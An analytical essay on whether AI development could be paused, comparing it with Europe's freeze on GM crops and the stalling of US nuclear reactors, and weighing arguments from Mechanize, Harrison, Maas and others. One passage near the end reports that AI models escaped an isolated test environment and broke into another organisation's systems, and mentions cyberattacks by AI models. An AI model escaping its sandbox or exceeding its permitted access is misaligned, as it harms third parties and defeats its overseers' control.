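Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI because utilities that gave up reactors could build coal plants instead. In its view, societies can restrain a technology when something else does the job almost as well and as cheaply. Advanced AI would have no such substitute, it argues, so a country that refused it would fall behind. Mechanize considers nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else could match them and many countries built them.

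*Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply by Drago, the co-founder of an AI company, objects that this theory can't be proved wrong. If a society gives up a technology, the theory's defenders can always say afterwards that the technology was not decisive.

Both cases support the narrower point about substitutes. European farmers could plant ordinary maize instead of GM maize, and the EU approved hardly any GM crops for them to grow. They had no adequate replacement for imported soya, which the EU continued to allow. The theory would be easier to test if Mechanize said in advance how large an advantage makes a technology unstoppable.

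The answer also depends on what a pause would forbid. If the pause covers only new and more capable models, the substitute is the models people already use. Those may be good enough for most customers, but not for a government that expects a rival to get better ones.

### What the protests achieved

In *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protests could bring about a US pause within about five years. In a shorter companion study of several technologies, Harrison argued that a technology compared with AI should have similar forces behind it, such as large companies or rivalry between states, and that people should have similar reasons for restraining it, such as fear of a catastrophe. Electricity is a poor comparison by these criteria because individual inventors developed much of it, even though AI may prove as widely useful.

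GM crops met the criteria fairly well. Powerful companies wanted to sell them, and the crops had caused no disaster that could explain the public's hostility. But they mattered much less to military rivalry than AI does.

Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Harrison links this to protests and to "trigger events", including mad cow disease, the first GM shipments and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Small demonstrations got a lot of press coverage. Campaigners also had allies in government, especially in Green parties, and national governments had enough power over GM crops to act on their own.

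The companion study estimates that protests raised the chance of the European freeze by 30 to 50 percentage points. The quantity it estimates is

Influence = chance of a freeze with protests − chance of a freeze without them

Nobody can observe how likely the freeze was with the protests, or how likely it would have been without them. The first chance may have been well below 100% even though the freeze happened. Suppose the chances were 70% with the protests and 30% without them. The protests then added 40 percentage points, but someone who assumed they made the freeze certain would credit them with 70.

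The Commission could have approved new crops without the five governments that wanted a suspension, so the freeze was not certain. Harrison overstates those governments' power by writing that they held the Commission hostage.

Campaigners who hope to repeat the GM freeze with AI would need more than public anger. European protesters benefited from a law that kept GM crops off the market until officials approved them, so officials could stop a crop by doing nothing. A US company does not need a licence to train a model, so the training goes ahead if officials do nothing.

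The companion study also counts US reactors as a partial success for protesters. This credits protesters with much that falling demand and a shortage of money caused. In *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) makes a similar correction, adding competition from gas and flat electricity demand to over-regulation as causes of nuclear power's problems, and finds the three hard to rank. This explanation fits the failed revival after 2007 well, but in the 1970s nuclear power's main competitor was coal.

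### Counting only the technologies that stopped

Harrison looked for cases in which protests might have worked. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but it can't show how often protests succeed. Suppose 100 technologies met serious objections, and people protested publicly against 60 of them:

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With protests | 6 | 54 | 10% |
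| Without protests | 4 | 36 | 10% |

In this invented example, protests have no effect. But a researcher who studied only the six technologies in the first column that had faced protests would find six apparent successes.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people usually underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that states abandoned. He adds that when people do come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

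Maas supports this with a long list of delayed or abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. This weakens Mechanize's favourite example, although the surviving programmes were enough to create a lasting danger.

Many items on the list have little to do with caution. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish and that some projects ended because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work.

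Neither US reactors nor European GM crops are on Maas's list. Both would fit it poorly, because the reactors kept running and European animals kept eating GM feed.

Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. Restraint has been more likely when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas judged these conditions weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has since grown, at least of data centres, but AI companies still sell products at every stage of development and compete with one another. In France, a single institution, EDF, could end reactor orders by not placing any more, whereas no single AI company can end the training of new models.

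### Warnings about lost benefits

Supporters of faster growth use the reactor case to show what is lost through restraint. In the newsletter *The axis of US decline*, Pethokoukis (2026) sees the same resistance to progress in opposition to reactors, data centres and AI, and asks what the US would look like if it had followed a 1960s Atomic Energy Commission plan for 1,000 reactors by 2000.

If the United States had built 1,000 reactors, it would probably have had far too many. If each had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and ran for 8,000 hours a year, together they would have produced 8 trillion kilowatt-hours, about twice as much electricity as Americans used in 2021. Cheap power might have encouraged people to use more, but France ended up with a surplus after building only 58 reactors. A smaller US programme could still have replaced a lot of coal, which is a better basis for arguing that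 the country lost benefits when reactor orders stopped.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares opponents of data centres with the Clamshell Alliance, which occupied the Seabrook site. It presents the alliance's failure as a good outcome because Seabrook now supplies nearly 8% of New England's electricity. That is a benefit, but the comparison should also include the cost, since Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt and New Hampshire customers paid for the rescue.

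People can accept that the United States lost a lot by neglecting nuclear power and still want to stop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign for a worldwide ban on developing AI far more capable than humans. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, written to accompany their 2025 book, they say the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear industry through regulation, and that this was a mistake. But they also treat it as proof that governments can stop a technology, and would rather governments used that power on AI.

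The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is, which neither historical case can settle. A reactor accident can contaminate a region, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI they want to ban to kill everyone. If they are right, no benefit could justify building it, but if the danger is small, a long pause could repeat the mistake they see in nuclear policy.

### The fear of an accident

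Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue for safety rules because they fear a public backlash. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that accidents derailed nuclear power and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. It cites a statistical analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and recommends that the government prepare for major AI risks instead of cutting its expertise.

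The 72% figure probably overstates the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities usually started building a reactor several years after ordering it, so the fall in orders in the mid-1970s would have reduced construction in the United States around 1979 or later even without the accident.

The GM freeze also suggests that avoiding accidents may not be enough to keep the public's support. No GM crop had caused a disaster, and the scandal that most damaged trust in food safety was about beef. Harrison similarly expects that a trigger event for AI need not injure anyone, and could be mass redundancies or a strike by safety researchers.

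AI has since had its own alarming incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another organisation's systems. In September Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, cited recent cyberattacks by AI models in an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

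In 2023 Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause. Campaigners now have some prominent allies, although Amodei wants companies to pace their progress while Sanders wants Congress to stop it. In 1999 a minority of governments could block votes on GM crops, but supporters of an AI pause would need a majority in Congress to pass a law.

### Whether restraint only moves a technology elsewhere

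Maas describes the common objection that if one country slowed AI, less careful developers abroad would take the lead. The area planted with GM crops worldwide nearly tripled during the European freeze, and people sometimes cite this as proof. But farmers in the United States and Argentina were already planting more GM crops before the freeze began. Proving that the freeze moved GM farming elsewhere would require evidence that those farmers planted more because Europeans planted less.

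The reactor case supports the objection even less. France had agreed on a large programme before US orders collapsed, and there is little sign that EDF built extra reactors because American utilities cancelled theirs.

Research can move more easily than farms and power stations. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, and Harrison expects AI companies would leave California for Texas if California restricted training. Even then, some slowing might remain. Suppose a country stops projects that would have used 100,000 chips, and foreign companies buy 40,000 of those chips for similar projects. Such projects would still use 60,000 fewer chips worldwide, but a larger share of the chips in use would be in countries without the restriction.

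### Growing and importing, training and using

Since 1998 the EU has mostly refused to let farmers grow new GM crops but has let them import GM feed. An equivalent AI policy would bar companies from training advanced models in the EU but let residents use models trained elsewhere.

| GM crops in Europe | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| Field trials | Experimental training runs |
| Growing a GM crop | Training an advanced model |
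| Importing GM soya | Using a model trained abroad |
| Labels on food made from GM crops | Labels on material made with AI |
| A national ban on an approved crop | Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 |

For most residents, such a policy would change little at first. Harrison notes that limits on training future models need not take away the ones people already use, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a worldwide ban. The companies that train models would bear most of the cost, as seed companies did in Europe. Businesses inside the bloc would also pay foreign developers, much as European livestock farmers paid for American and Argentine soya.

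The analogy works less well for the risks. Many of the environmental objections to GM crops concerned European fields, so a country could avoid much of the feared harm by not growing them. If the main fear is that somebody will create an uncontrollable AI, a bloc gains little protection by stopping development only within its own borders.

One country's refusal restricts AI less than it restricts GM crops, partly because models can be copied. GM maize needs land, so each country that refuses to grow it reduces the possible harvest, but a developer can train a model once and serve customers everywhere. A bloc without leading developers might therefore ban training and have almost no effect on the models its residents use.

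The result would be different if the main producer stopped. The United States had more than half of the world's GM crop area in 2006, so a US refusal to grow GM crops would have mattered far more than Europe's did. Harrison thinks a temporary US moratorium on AI training is the most realistic comparison, because the United States has many of the leading developers and strategic control over advanced chips.

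A bloc with many customers could also put pressure on foreign developers by restricting use. An AI developer might accept safety conditions to keep a large market, just as the fear of losing buyers abroad helped persuade Monsanto to shelve its GM wheat. But an online service is harder to keep out than a shipload of grain, which customs officers can test. After Italy banned ChatGPT, downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 400%. Governments could enforce a ban more easily against large companies, which sign contracts and keep records.

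Restrictions on using AI would probably also meet more resistance than restrictions on training new models. Businesses that already depend on AI, as European livestock farmers depend on GM feed, would defend their access to it, but nobody depends on an untrained model yet.

A ban on training could still weaken over time. In June 2026, eight years after a court ruled that the EU's GM rules covered gene-edited plants, the EU changed those rules. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the change the most radical in three decades. A bloc that refused to train AI models would probably face pressure to relent sooner, because its companies could see foreign models improve within months.
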